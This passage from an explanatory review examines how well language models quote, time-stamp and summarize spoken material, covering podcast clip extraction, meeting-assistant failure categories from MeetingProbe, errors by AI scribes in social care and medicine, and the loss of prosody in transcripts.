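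Long sentences made this worse. The quotes fully supported 59% of Claude's claims under 25 words, but only 28% of those with 35 words or more. Over half of its claims were that long. GPT-5.4 did better at every length, so sentence length explains only part of the gap between the two models.

A written digest of an interview can have the same fault. Suppose the digest includes the statement that the mayor wants to keep the plant open until a new line is running, with the quote "closing it would leave the town without power" as evidence. The statement is correct and the quote is exact, but the quote doesn't support the time limit.

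Suppose the digest says, without qualification, that the mayor opposes closing the plant, and offers the same quote. The judge in the clinical test was given only the question, the claim and the quotes. It would probably accept this pair, because the quote seems to support the claim. The limiting words, "until the new line runs", come just before the quote starts.

### Exact quotes out of context

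Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, found a few errors of this second kind in answers that GPT-4 had assembled from quotations of web pages and other written texts. Human annotators judged whether each cited source supported at least one claim in the sentence that cited it. Only three of 1,383 citations failed, and in all three GPT-4 had used the quote out of context.

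One of these answers quoted the statement that the right to property under India's constitution is a legal right but not a fundamental one. The statement is true, but it came from an exam question that listed it among statements for students to judge. It was not presented there as fact, just as the mayor was not asserting that the plant should close tomorrow.

Exact quotation was still the safest way to present the material. When GPT-4 reworded and condensed the same quotations, 23 of 998 citations failed, about ten times the rate for exact quotations. Annotators also took over 40% longer to check paraphrased sentences than quoted ones.

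The rate of three in 1,383 is probably far too low an estimate for interviews and podcasts. Web pages and encyclopedia articles mostly state facts directly, whereas people in conversation often report views they don't hold, make jokes and correct themselves. The annotators also applied a lenient standard, since a source had to support only one claim in the sentence.

A judge meant to catch such errors needs both the quote and its source. After their string search, Xu and colleagues had a language model compare a sample of the answers with the full statute, because a quotation can appear in the text even when the reasoning based on it is unsound. For an interview, the judge would need the transcript and would need to be asked who holds the quoted view and under what conditions.

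## Finding a quotation in hours of audio: the Congressional Record podcast

To play a quotation to listeners, software also needs its start and end times in the recording. *TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) measured how well language models find those two times. The test grew out of an automated podcast about the US Congress, in which a synthetic voice reads a language model's script and the software inserts short recordings of members speaking.

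### From the official record to the recording

A language model first picks quotes from the *Congressional Record*, the official account of debates, which names each speaker. The law requires the *Record* to be "substantially a verbatim report" (*Laws and Rules for Publication of the Congressional Record*). According to GPO's *House Practice* (2024), a manual of procedure, House members may authorize only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections to their remarks.

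Separately, the software downloads audio of the debate from YouTube. A transcription service turns it into a list of sentences, each with a start and end time in milliseconds. The last step is to find the quote in this second transcript.

In an invented example, the model's quote includes "These tariffs are taxes; and they're costing jobs here in the U.S." The transcript of the audio has "they are" and "United States" and starts a new sentence after "taxes", so an exact search would fail. Editors, transcription software and the model can all introduce such differences. The software may write "Rule XX" as "Rule 20" or end a sentence after "Mr.", and the model may turn "will not" into "won't" even when the prompt asks for exact words.

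Other parliaments edit more heavily. Finnish editors remove hesitations and correct slips of the tongue, and the transcript follows the day's agenda even if the chair took the topics in another order, according to *Finnish Parliament ASR corpus* (2022). *The ParlaSpeech Collection of Automatically Generated Speech and Text Datasets* (2024) lists further obstacles, including speech with no transcript and mismatched dates. *ASR Bundestag* (2023) added five seconds of audio at each end of a passage to avoid losing words, because the official German transcripts differed so much from the speech. This suits a speech dataset, but a clip cut that way would often start and stop mid-sentence.

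The podcast has two safeguards that a printed quotation lacks. Listeners hear the recording, so they get the speaker's own words even if the model changed a few. Each clip also has a single start time and end time, so it can't join separate passages. In a related project, McCammon asked GPT-5 for the last three sentences of a speech about police officers who died after the attack on the Capitol. It returned two consecutive sentences, skipped the next two, and then returned the closing one. In print, that would be an unmarked splice, but a recording from the first of these sentences to the last would include the two that GPT-5 skipped.

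### What the test found

The main test used a House session of 11 June 2025, which lasted just over four hours. Its transcript has 2,772 sentences, or about 120,000 tokens. McCammon sampled 60 passages from it, twelve each of one, two, three, five and ten consecutive sentences, and gave each passage to six models three times. An answer counted as exact only if both timestamps were right. For a second round, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the six models, reworded the passages slightly without changing their meaning.

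The layout of the prompt mattered a great deal. The transcription service's format puts each sentence after its times. With exact quotes and this format, the six models averaged 64% when the quote came after the transcript and 76% when it came before. Models process their input in order, so a model given the quote first can take it into account as it processes each sentence. With the quote first, putting each sentence before its times raised the average to 84%.

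A further experiment tested only Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized model, with and without reasoning before it answered. Allowing it to reason raised its accuracy from 37% to between 71% and 77% in the weakest layout, where each sentence came after its timestamps and the quote came last. In the strongest layout, accuracy rose from 89% to about 95%. The model averaged fewer than 850 tokens of reasoning, however many it was allowed.

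Making the transcript longer had little effect on accuracy at first. McCammon joined several sessions together and tested the same model with reasoning turned off. The model found more than 95% of exact quotes in transcripts of up to 400,000 tokens, which is over 13 hours of debate, and 84% at 900,000 tokens. For reworded quotes, accuracy was about 85% at 400,000 tokens and 69% at 900,000.

The software also needs to recognize when a quote isn't there. McCammon tested this by searching the transcript for passages from the next day's session, and reports that models correctly rejected 95–100% of them. The three GPT-5 models made no errors, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the six, wrongly returned times in four of 18 attempts with ten-sentence passages.

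These passages were entirely absent. A harder case is a quote that is nearly right but is missing the word "not". The search would probably find the original sentence, and listeners would hear a recording that contradicts the narrator's introduction. The test doesn't include this case, because all the rewording preserved the meaning.

### Narrowing the search first

McCammon recommends ordinary text search for exact quotes because it is cheaper and more reliable than a language model. For reworded quotes, a two-stage method works much better than having a model search the whole transcript.

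The first stage uses RapidFuzz, a free program that scores how similar two strings of characters are. It compares the quote with every sentence in the transcript and keeps up to three that score above 70%. It also searches the whole transcript as one unbroken string, which works better for short fragments. The software then adds the sentences around each match, including more of them for longer quotes. For a three-sentence quote, it adds six sentences on each side. Finally, it merges excerpts that overlap.

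In the second stage, a language model reads only these excerpts, about 20 sentences in total, and returns the start and end times. The table shows the results for reworded quotes.

| Model | Accuracy, whole transcript | Accuracy, two stages | Cost per correct answer, in US cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.1% | 90.0% | 1.54 → 0.06 |
| GPT-5 nano | 72.2% | 93.3% | 0.62 → 0.05 |
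| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.2% | 97.8% | 2.56 → 0.24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 84.4% | 97.8% | 2.40 → 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1% | 100% | 9.87 → 1.27 |
| GPT-5 | 95.6% | 100% | 12.44 → 0.93 |

The average response time also halved, to about eight seconds. The exact gains are less certain than they look because another table in the paper lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 87.8% on the whole transcript, not 82.2%. The perfect scores come from only 60 different passages in one session, and a system that failed on 5% of passages would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 60 right.

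All six models date from 2025, and newer ones should do better on the whole transcript. The rewording is a bigger limitation because it was synthetic and mild. The reworded passages were on average 91% similar to the originals, and an official record can differ from the actual speech much more than that. The paper has a single author, and its six-model comparison used one transcription service.

### When a cut is off by one sentence

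Many of the wrong answers were off by one sentence at the start or end. McCammon calls these off-by-one errors and reports an "adjusted" accuracy that counts them as correct. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 66 such errors in 180 attempts with the weakest layout, where its strict accuracy was 38.9% and its adjusted accuracy 75.6%. With the strongest layout, it made nine, and its scores were 91.1% and 96.1%.

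The layout may explain many of these errors. When each sentence's times come before it, the numbers right after a sentence belong to the next one, so a model that finds the right words can easily take the wrong times.

The adjusted score makes sense if a person will check the clip, since they can correct its start or end within seconds. McCammon warns that a fully automated podcast may lose crucial context. His example is a speech against a bill on how Washington, D.C. deals with federal immigration agencies. The speaker first says that the bill's substance "is irrelevant", because Congress has no justification for legislating on local matters, and then offers to discuss it briefly. A model started the clip one sentence late, so listeners would hear only the brief discussion and take a secondary argument for the main one.

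At the end of the same passage, cutting a clip one sentence early would do more harm than cutting it one sentence late. The transcription software wrongly ended a sentence after "D.C.", splitting the speaker's appeal to respect the will of "D.C. residents by voting no". A clip that stopped at this false break would end with "respect the will of D.C." and sound finished, but it would omit the call to vote no. Running one sentence too long would only add "And I yield back", which takes a second.

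The same thing can happen with the three-sentence passage about the plant. Suppose the interviewer has just asked, "Should the plant close?", and the mayor goes on to say, "Now, about the library."

| Error | What listeners hear | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Starts one sentence early | The question, then the whole passage | Helpful context |
| Starts one sentence late | "I used to think so too. But until the new line runs …" | "So" refers to nothing, but the present view survives |
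| Ends one sentence early | "People keep telling me we should close the plant tomorrow. I used to think so too." | Only support for closing remains |
| Ends one sentence late | The whole passage, then "Now, about the library." | A loose end |

The strict score counts all four as failures and the adjusted score counts them all as successes, even though the third makes an argument against closing the plant now seem like an argument for doing so.

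A better score would count an off-by-one clip as correct only if the lost or added sentence left the speaker's commitments unchanged. Two people could write down those commitments for each passage before the test, as suggested earlier for audience experiments. Gemini 2.5 Flash's result would then fall between its strict and adjusted scores, which differ by five percentage points with the strongest layout and almost 37 with the weakest.

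It would also help to count separately the clips that change the speaker's meaning, because they can do more harm than a complete miss. A listener will notice a clip from the wrong debate, but a clip that stops after "I used to think so too" sounds complete even though it omits what the speaker thinks now.

Software could catch most of these errors before publication by comparing the quote it was looking for with the transcript between the two times the model returned. A missing sentence would be obvious. The published method accepts the model's answer without this check. If it's still unclear where to cut, keeping an extra sentence is usually safer than losing one, unless the extra sentence belongs to another speaker.

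### Searching the audio directly

Some newer systems locate passages directly from the audio, without a transcript. In *GigaChat Audio*, Kutsakov, Sadovina and colleagues (2026) asked models when a given phrase was spoken in meetings of 15 to 50 minutes. The median error was 1.0 second for Gemini 3 Flash but 290.5 seconds for Qwen3-Omni. Their own model had a median error of 3.5 seconds with a written time marker inserted into the audio input every minute, and 66 seconds without the markers.

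A one-second error could remove most of "People keep telling me". *ChronosAudio* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave no credit to answers that were off by more than a tenth of a second. All 16 models scored zero on recordings longer than five minutes, though the speech was synthetic. The two results are compatible, since a model that is typically a second off would score almost nothing by that standard.

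Other tests measure overlap, which is the time the predicted and correct passages share, divided by the total time that either covers. *TAG-Bench* (Dai, Shu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 systems on finding described sounds or topics in recordings of up to 20 minutes. The best system reached an overlap of at least 70% on only 21.5% of queries.

Overlap has the same weakness as the adjusted score. If a one-minute clip should end with the mayor's warning about lost power, a version that leaves out the warning still has an overlap of about 93%.

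Finding the right part of a recording is easier than finding exactly where the relevant passage starts and ends. *ReListen* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used an audio model to score every 20-second window of a recording by how likely it was to help answer a question. In one collection of recordings of 35 to 79 minutes, the best minute of audio at least partly overlapped the relevant passage for 88.5% of questions, compared with 58.8% for the better of two transcript searches. On a separate test of locating events, the method reached an overlap of 30% for 77.2% of queries, but 70% for only 19.2%.

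Forced alignment, which works out when a speaker said each word of a known text, can place the start and end of a clip more precisely. Shao, Su and colleagues (2026) used it in *Listening with Time* to correct the times of spoken sentences in a collection of long recordings. The average error on 200 samples fell from 672 to 102 milliseconds, or from about two words of ordinary speech to a third of a word. A podcast could use a model to find the passage and forced alignment to choose where to cut.

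### Choosing the quote

McCammon tested passages sampled from a transcript, not quotes the podcast's model had picked, so the results don't show whether the model's choices represent the speeches fairly. A clip with perfect times could still mislead if it contained only a member's description of an opponent's view, like Obama's in the passage about small-minded people. The narrator could supply the missing context, but only if another language model, which writes the script, had interpreted the speech correctly.

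The second-stage model in the two-stage method already has several sentences on either side of the quote, so with little extra work the same prompt could ask who holds the quoted view and under what conditions. To catch qualifications further from the quote, the model that picks quotes from the *Record* should answer the same questions with the whole speech in its prompt.

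## Assistants that summarize meetings: the MeetingProbe tests

A meeting assistant, such as Microsoft Copilot or Zoom AI Companion, usually paraphrases what people said, unlike a podcast that plays the recording. Someone who missed a meeting can ask what the group decided or who objected, and may treat the answer as the record of the meeting.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that looks for questions meeting assistants get wrong, and MeetingProbe, the set of questions and answers it produced. The researchers work at Microsoft, but they tested language models that they had told to answer from a transcript, not Copilot or competing products.

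### How the search works

A fixed list of questions can find only the weaknesses its writers thought of. This program instead uses the scores from earlier rounds of questions to choose what to ask next. It works on one transcript at a time and asks up to ten questions in each of 20 rounds. The process has five stages.

1. A planner chooses which kinds of reasoning to test, such as recalling who said something or putting events in order. It receives the results of earlier questions but never the transcript, so a striking passage can't distract it. It can try something new, repeat a productive kind of question elsewhere in the meeting, or change direction.
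2. A question writer, which does have the transcript, turns each plan into a question that someone at the meeting might ask. The software discards questions that closely resemble earlier ones.
3. A quality check rejects questions that the transcript can't answer, that ask for opinion or speculation, or that sound like an exam. The writer gets one chance to replace each rejected question.
4. The assistant answers.
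5. A judge called MARC scores the answer from 1 to 5 on faithfulness (whether the transcript supports every claim) and on completeness (whether the answer covers everything relevant). It receives only the transcript, the question and the answer. If it also knew that the planner expected a mistake, it might be readier to find one.

An answer fails if either score is 3 or lower, so a perfectly faithful answer can fail by leaving something out. If the lower score is 4, the program counts the answer as a near miss.

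The planner also gets a score for each kind of reasoning, called an upper confidence bound (UCB). It is an optimistic guess at how many failures that kind of question might still produce:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(d)=\hat{\mu}_d+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{k_d}}$$

Here $d$ is the kind of reasoning, and $\hat{\mu}_d$ is the share of questions testing $d$ that produced failures, with each near miss counted as half a failure. $N$ is the number of questions asked so far, $k_d$ is the number that tested $d$, and the constant $c$ is 1.

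Suppose the program has asked 100 questions. Twenty of them tested who said what, and produced three failures and two near misses. Their rate is 4/20, or 0.20, and the second term is √(4.6/20), or 0.48, for a total of 0.68. Three others tested the order of events and produced one near miss. Their rate is only 0.17, but the second term is √(4.6/3), or 1.24, for a total of 1.41. The formula therefore favours more questions about order.

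When failures are this rare, the second term of the UCB score usually outweighs the first, so the score mostly measures how little the program has tried an option. That may be why removing the score made little difference. In tests on five transcripts, with three runs on each, the full program found failures in 7.1% of answers. Without the UCB scores, it found them in 6.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. The rate fell to 2.9% when the program chose kinds of reasoning at random instead of using the planner.

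The two versions started out about even, with less than one failure each in the first round, but the gap then widened. This suggests the planner was learning from the results, not just starting with better guesses.

### Failure rates

The 20 transcripts come from QMSum, an existing collection. Six are product design meetings in which four people played assigned roles, six are meetings of research groups, and eight are parliamentary sessions. MeetingProbe contains 3,009 question-and-answer pairs, of which 1,047 are failures and 1,962 are correct answers to demanding questions. Failures make up about a third of the pairs only because the team left out most of the correct answers from the search, which involved roughly 10,000 questions.

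| Model | Answers that failed | Share of failures that were severe | Severe failures per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 5.2% | 27% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 19% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 15.3% | 39% | 6.0 |

A failure is severe if either score is 2 or lower. Khairy and colleagues write that the share of failures that are severe rises as models get weaker, but GPT-4.1 has the lowest share of the three. The last column, which is the product of the two before it, does rise steadily. All three models now have successors, which should fail less often.

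Every model failed most often on the design meetings and least often on the parliamentary sessions. GPT-5.2-chat's failure rates were 7.0% and 3.4%, respectively. A podcast where people interrupt each other and change the subject is probably closer to a design meeting than to a parliamentary session.

The program concentrates on whatever goes wrong, so none of these rates measures how often an assistant fails in ordinary use. Suppose an assistant fails on 2% of routine questions and 20% of questions about who objected first. If a program detects this and spends half its questions on objections, it will report a failure rate of 11%. If only one in 50 of users' questions is about objections, they will see a rate of about 2.4%.

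The 2.9% rate from random probing doesn't reflect everyday use either. The question writer still targeted particular kinds of reasoning and the software removed repeated questions, whereas real users often ask "what did we decide?"

Assistants could also make more errors in ordinary use than in the test. The quality check removes questions with no answer in the transcript, such as a request for the deadline when nobody set one, and these can lead an assistant to make up an answer. Outside the test, assistants also depend on automatic transcripts, which contain misheard words and wrong speaker labels. A full summary also makes many claims. If it made ten, each with a 3% chance of being wrong, about one summary in four would contain an error.

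The models are hard to compare from the table, because the search adapted to each one and so produced different questions for each. The team also tested all three models, and two from other developers, on every question that any of the three had failed. GPT-5.2-chat failed 32.4% of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 48.2%, GPT-4.1 58.5%, Llama-3.3-70B 64.4% and GPT-4.1-mini 76.4%. Half of those questions were in the set because GPT-4.1-mini had failed them, which inflates its rate. DeepSeek and Llama can be compared more fairly, since no questions were chosen because either had failed them. All five models failed 124 of the questions.

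### Eight ways to misreport a meeting

A language model sorted the failures into eight categories. To illustrate them, suppose the mayor discusses the power plant with two officials, Ana and Ben. Ben asks, "Could we close it in June?" The mayor says, "Maybe, if the line's done by then." Ana says June feels tight and that someone should ring the contractor. Then they move on to the library.

| Category | Share of failures | Example of a wrong answer | What happened |
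|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident paraphrase | 27.3% | "Ana said the line won't be ready by June." | She said June felt tight |
| Unjustified quantification | 16.9% | "The group compared three closing dates." | Only June came up |
| Speaker misattribution | 16.0% | "The mayor suggested closing the plant in June." | Ben raised it |
| Overstated decision finality | 13.4% | "They agreed to close the plant in June." | They left it open |
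| Fabricated action items | 10.4% | "Ana will ring the contractor." | Nobody took the job |
| False temporal precedence | 8.6% | "The mayor set a condition after hearing Ana's doubts." | The mayor spoke first |
| Mischaracterized intent | 4.0% | "Ben wants to close the plant to save money." | Ben gave no reason |
| Unsupported participant enumeration | 3.3% | "Four people discussed the date." | Three did |

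Four of these categories directly change what a speaker seems to believe: overconfident paraphrase, misattribution, overstated finality and mischaracterized intent. Together they make up 61% of the failures.

**Overconfident paraphrase** turns vague speech into a definite claim. People in meetings say "this" or "too great" without explaining what they mean, and an assistant that has to write a full sentence picks one interpretation. A faithful answer would keep the vagueness and report that Ana thought June was tight but didn't say why. Some of these cases may be partly due to flawed questions, since the quality check should arguably have rejected any question about a passage too ambiguous to support a definite answer.

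**Speaker misattribution** does little harm when everyone agrees, but it can reverse someone's position in a dispute. It made up 10.7% of GPT-5.2-chat's failures and 19.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's. The transcripts already named the speakers, so diarization mistakes would add to these errors.

**Overstated finality** can misrepresent several people at once. "They agreed to close the plant in June" implies that the mayor accepted the date unconditionally and that Ana accepted a plan she had just questioned. It also hides that the question is still open, so a reader has no reason to raise it again.

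Fabricated action items similarly turn a suggestion into a promise. They accounted for 15.8% of GPT-5.2-chat's failures, compared with 8.3% of GPT-4.1's, and Khairy and colleagues call them the stronger model's distinctive failure. But GPT-5.2-chat failed half as often overall, and both models invented an action item in about 0.8% of their answers, so the newer model had reduced other kinds of failure but not this one. The estimate for GPT-5.2-chat is based on only 28 cases.

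**Mischaracterized intent** is rare but hard to notice, because a summary can report the speaker's position correctly and get only the reason wrong. In the paper's example, an assistant reports that a speaker objected to the cost of something when the speaker had objected to how it looked. The reason matters because it helps other people work out what might change the speaker's mind. If a summary reported that the mayor was keeping the plant open to protect jobs, nobody would expect the new power line to change the mayor's decision.

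The categories overlap, since "they agreed" is also an overconfident paraphrase. None covers omissions, even though an incomplete answer counts as a failure. If an assistant reported Ben's idea and the mayor's "maybe" but left out Ana's doubts, the answer would have to go into a category meant for something else. When MARC scored only faithfulness, the search's failure rate fell from 7.1% to 5.2%, so perhaps a quarter of failures depend on an omission.

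### How far to trust the judge

MARC is GPT-5.2 with a detailed scoring guide. Its scores determine which answers count as failures and also guide the search. The team tested MARC on 90 answers about six meetings that they had not used to write the guide. Each of 30 questions had a good answer, a shallow answer from a small model, and an answer the team had deliberately damaged, for example by swapping the speakers or cutting everything after the first 40%.

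The rank correlation between MARC's scores and the expected ratings was 0.66 for faithfulness and 0.73 for completeness. In the simpler pass-or-fail judgment, 85% of the answers MARC flagged were expected failures, and it flagged 81% of the expected failures, for an F1 of 0.83 (margin of error 0.74 to 0.90).

Most of this ground truth came from other models. GPT models wrote the answers, and three Claude Sonnet 4 judges set the expected ratings, which the researchers then audited themselves. Using another company's model as the judge guards against it favouring answers from its own model family, but not against mistakes that both families make. The paper reports no human check of the 1,047 failures.

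The 85% probably doesn't apply to the search either. Two-thirds of the test answers were shallow or damaged by design, whereas the search mostly produced good answers, which give a judge many more chances to fail a good answer by mistake. MARC failed 5.2% of GPT-5.2-chat's answers. If it wrongly failed 2% of good answers, more than a third of those failures would be false alarms. The planner could increase that share by asking for more of whatever MARC tends to misjudge.

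In a second test, GPT-5.2 planted one error in each of 239 answers that MARC had passed, and MARC caught 219 of the errors (91.6%). It caught 93 of 95 swapped speakers and 55 of 58 reversed claims, but only 44 of 56 changed numbers. The planted errors are cruder than most of the failures in MeetingProbe. None of them turned a "maybe" into a "yes" or a discussion into a decision, but overconfident paraphrase and overstated finality make up 41% of the MeetingProbe failures, and MARC may well be worse at catching those.

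### Human labels: DIAL-SUMMER

DIAL-SUMMER, Ramnath and colleagues' study of chat summaries, gives some idea of how much worse. Human annotators labelled errors that a summarizing model had made on its own. Two people checked each summary for each type of error, and the researchers settled disagreements. The conversations were typed exchanges between a person and an AI assistant, so they had only two speakers and no crosstalk.

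The scheme has two levels of error. Dialogue-level errors concern the structure of the conversation, such as who spoke, in what order, and whether the summary skips a turn. Within-turn errors concern what someone said. The table gives two models' balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty summaries a model flagged and the share of sound ones it passed.

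| Error | Level | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns in the wrong order | Dialogue | 78% | 73% |
| Missed turn | Dialogue | 83% | 60% |
| Wrong speaker | Dialogue | 71% | 73% |
| Speaker's claim stated as fact | Dialogue | 78% | 57% |
| Details linked wrongly | Within turn | 69% | 54% |
| Changed meaning | Within turn | 55% | 52% |
| Invented statement | Within turn | 63% | 65% |
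| Added explanation | Within turn | 73% | 73% |

The scheme has two more error types, which the models were not asked to detect. One is an assumption about a speaker's identity, such as their gender, which never occurred. The other is the omission of even one detail, a strict standard that 73.4% of the summaries failed.

A summary that puts events in the wrong order can make someone look bad. In one conversation, a person asked for fun shows to watch in the morning, the assistant suggested some, and the person then explained that they wanted talk shows. The summary moved that requirement into the first request, so the assistant seemed to have ignored it. If a summary of the plant meeting put Ana's doubts before Ben's question, Ben would seem to be dismissing her.

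The annotators also recorded where errors occurred. The summaries most often skipped turns from the middle of the conversation, and invented material tended to appear at the end of the summary, as a comment added by the summarizer. An editor short of time could check those two places first.

MARC caught 98% of planted speaker swaps, while GPT-5 scored 71% on natural ones. The models, texts and measures differ, but planted errors are probably easier to find. Both models barely beat guessing on "changed meaning", the category closest to overconfident paraphrase and overstated decisions. If MARC has the same weakness, the search has missed many such errors, because it can find only what its judge marks down.

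### Note-takers in use

Councils and clinics already rely on software that drafts official records from conversations. According to the charity CARE (2026), 85 British local authorities use such tools in social care. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a study of these tools in February 2026. It drew on 39 interviews in England and Scotland, mostly with social workers.

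One of its researchers, Oliver Bruff, presented the findings in a CELCIS webinar on children's care, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Some social workers said the tools had halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes. But they had also found invented content in care records.

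*Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the British Association of Social Workers, reports that one tool "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had never mentioned it. The social worker caught the error by checking the draft. Interviews can show that such errors happen, but not how often. The councils may not know how often either, since the institute found their approach to evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*.

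The usual safeguard is for a person to review every note. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services for Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, said at the same webinar that staff there must edit each note and take responsibility for it. Invented suicidal thoughts are hard to miss, but a reviewer could much more easily overlook a note recording that a parent agreed to a parenting class when the parent only "might think about" it, especially if the review happens a few days later.

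Morgan compared the council's tool to a Dictaphone with a typewriter built in, and said that staff don't use it to analyse anything. But he also said that it "comes out with actions" after a supervision meeting. Deciding which remarks amount to an agreed action requires interpretation, and the assistants in the MeetingProbe tests sometimes got it wrong.

The best counts of errors come from medicine. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 test consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which draft clinical notes. Some were recordings with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote 40 of them. Claude Opus 5 proposed thousands of possible errors, and then it and GPT-5.5 each tried to refute the more important ones. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Two clinicians, working separately, upheld 32 of the 33 surviving errors they were shown.

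Several of these errors change the status of what someone said. Two of the products recorded a patient's account over the telephone as a physical examination by the doctor, which could not have happened. In one consultation, the clinician mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back, but two products recorded it as given, the same mistake as quoting the mayor's "I used to think so too" without the words that followed.

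Fox and colleagues also measured how much the error count depended on the reviewer's instructions. With the same model and evidence, the reviewer confirmed 9.3% of the proposed errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The share of sampled notes containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. MeetingProbe's rates similarly depend on its scoring guide and its cut-off of 3, so they are more useful for comparing models under one guide than as absolute figures.

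Errors in these records can affect medical treatment and court cases. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that AI scribes had got drug names and diagnoses wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). None of the 27 products in use is regulated as a medical device. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of the tools is "impacting the integrity of written documents" and creates significant risks for family justice. The British government is still encouraging social care services to use more AI, and issued guidance on it in November (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care*).

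Notes that people write contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison by the maker of one AI scribe, in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of the AI notes and in 20% of the notes physicians wrote about the same visits. In Joung, Nam and colleagues' *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, four social workers in South Korea tried an AI scribe for two weeks and reported that it picked up information they had missed while interviewing clients.

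## What a transcript leaves out of speech

The MeetingProbe tests used the transcript as the full record of each meeting, so they could not catch a misreading that only a listener would notice. Suppose a reporter asks the mayor about the firm building the new power line, and the mayor answers, "They've been wonderful." This is praise if the mayor says it warmly and at an ordinary pace, but a complaint if the mayor says it slowly, with a heavy stress on "wonderful" and a short laugh. The transcript is the same either way. A summary saying that the mayor praised the firm would pass any comparison with the transcript, but in the second case it would report the opposite of what the mayor meant.

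### How delivery changes meaning

Prosody is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and pauses of speech. It can reverse a sentence's meaning by marking it as sarcastic, and stress alone can change what a sentence implies. "*I* wouldn't close the plant" suggests that somebody else would, while "I wouldn't *close* the plant" suggests that the speaker might do something else with it, such as sell it. A "yes" after four seconds of silence sounds like a weaker promise than an immediate one. Laughter can mark a remark as a joke, though people also laugh when they are nervous.

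Delivery can also make a bad cut less harmful. In a clip of the mayor's abandoned view, listeners would hear the stress on "used" and the voice staying up at the end, and would expect a "but" to follow. Readers of the same words don't get those cues, so the printed quotation may mislead more people.

There is no single sarcastic tone of voice. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that slow speech is one of the most consistent signs of sarcasm across languages, but that studies of English disagree on whether the pitch rises or falls. People can still recognize sarcasm from the voice alone, sometimes before the speaker reaches the word that carries the sarcasm.

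*What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (Li, Nayak and Coler, 2026) tested how delivery affects perceived sarcasm when the words stay the same. A synthetic voice spoke 24 English sentences that could be sincere or sarcastic, each in all eight combinations of fast or slow speech, loud or soft volume, and lively or flat pitch. Sixty-six listeners rated how sarcastic the sentences sounded, from 1 to 5. Only loudness had a clear effect, and it raised the average rating by just 0.29. Agreement between individual listeners was also low, at about 0.15 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

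The listeners heard each sentence without context, which probably explains much of the disagreement. People who hear a short clip are in a similar position. Sound alone is sometimes not enough to recognize sarcasm. People reviewed the 50 clips on which the sarcasm detector in *ProSarc* (2026) had the lowest confidence and found that 24% required seeing the speaker. If a remark could be either praise or a complaint, a summary should quote it and link to the recording instead of choosing one reading.

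### Summaries written from audio

People who summarize a recording by ear could, in principle, report how someone said something. *Beyond Transcripts* (Chaparala, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries written from audio with ones written from transcripts. The study used 13 telephone conversations of about five minutes each, and people typed the transcripts so that speech recognition errors would not affect the result. Eighteen native English speakers wrote and edited the summaries.

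The ten workflows differed in whether the writer started from the audio or the transcript, and in who edited the summary. Some writers revised their own summary after getting the other version. In other workflows, a second person edited it, using either the same version as the writer or both. In the longest workflows, four new people edited the summary in turn, all working from the audio or all from the transcript. Four language models also summarized the calls, one of which, GPT-4o Audio, takes sound as input.

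To measure informativeness, the researchers combined all the summaries of a call and had a language model extract up to 30 key facts from them. The model then counted how many of these facts each summary contained. The table gives the results for some of the workflows and all four models.

| Summary | Key facts included | Length, as a share of the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| From audio, unedited | 19% | 27% |
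| From audio, revised by its writer with the transcript | 28% | 35% |
| From audio, after one peer edit | 41% | 56% |
| From audio, after four peer edits | 48% | 87% |
| From transcript, unedited | 38% | 55% |
| From transcript, after four peer edits | 39% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 63% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 59% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 59% |

Unedited summaries from audio were half as long as those from transcripts and contained half as many of the facts. A missed detail is harder to find in a recording than in a transcript, which a reader can scan. Peer editing improved the summaries, mostly in the first edit, probably because gaps in a very short summary are easy to spot.

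After repeated peer editing, the audio-based summaries did not differ statistically significantly in informativeness from any of the models' summaries. But 13 calls are too few to show that they were equally informative, and 48% is well below Gemini's 64%. The edited summaries were also still 87% as long as the conversations.

The measure doesn't test faithfulness either, because its key facts come from the summaries, not the calls. An invented fact in a summary could enter the list and earn that summary a point.

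The study also doesn't show whether the audio-based summaries preserved anything about delivery. Chaparala and colleagues assume that they did, but acknowledge having no metric to check it. One of their results suggests that the writers preserved little. When people who had written from the transcript then heard the recording, they added and deleted only about 1% of the words. Perhaps tone rarely mattered in these calls, or perhaps the writers didn't think it belonged in a summary. The models' instructions, which follow the guidelines for the human writers, cover the main points, the speakers and the logical connections, but not tone.

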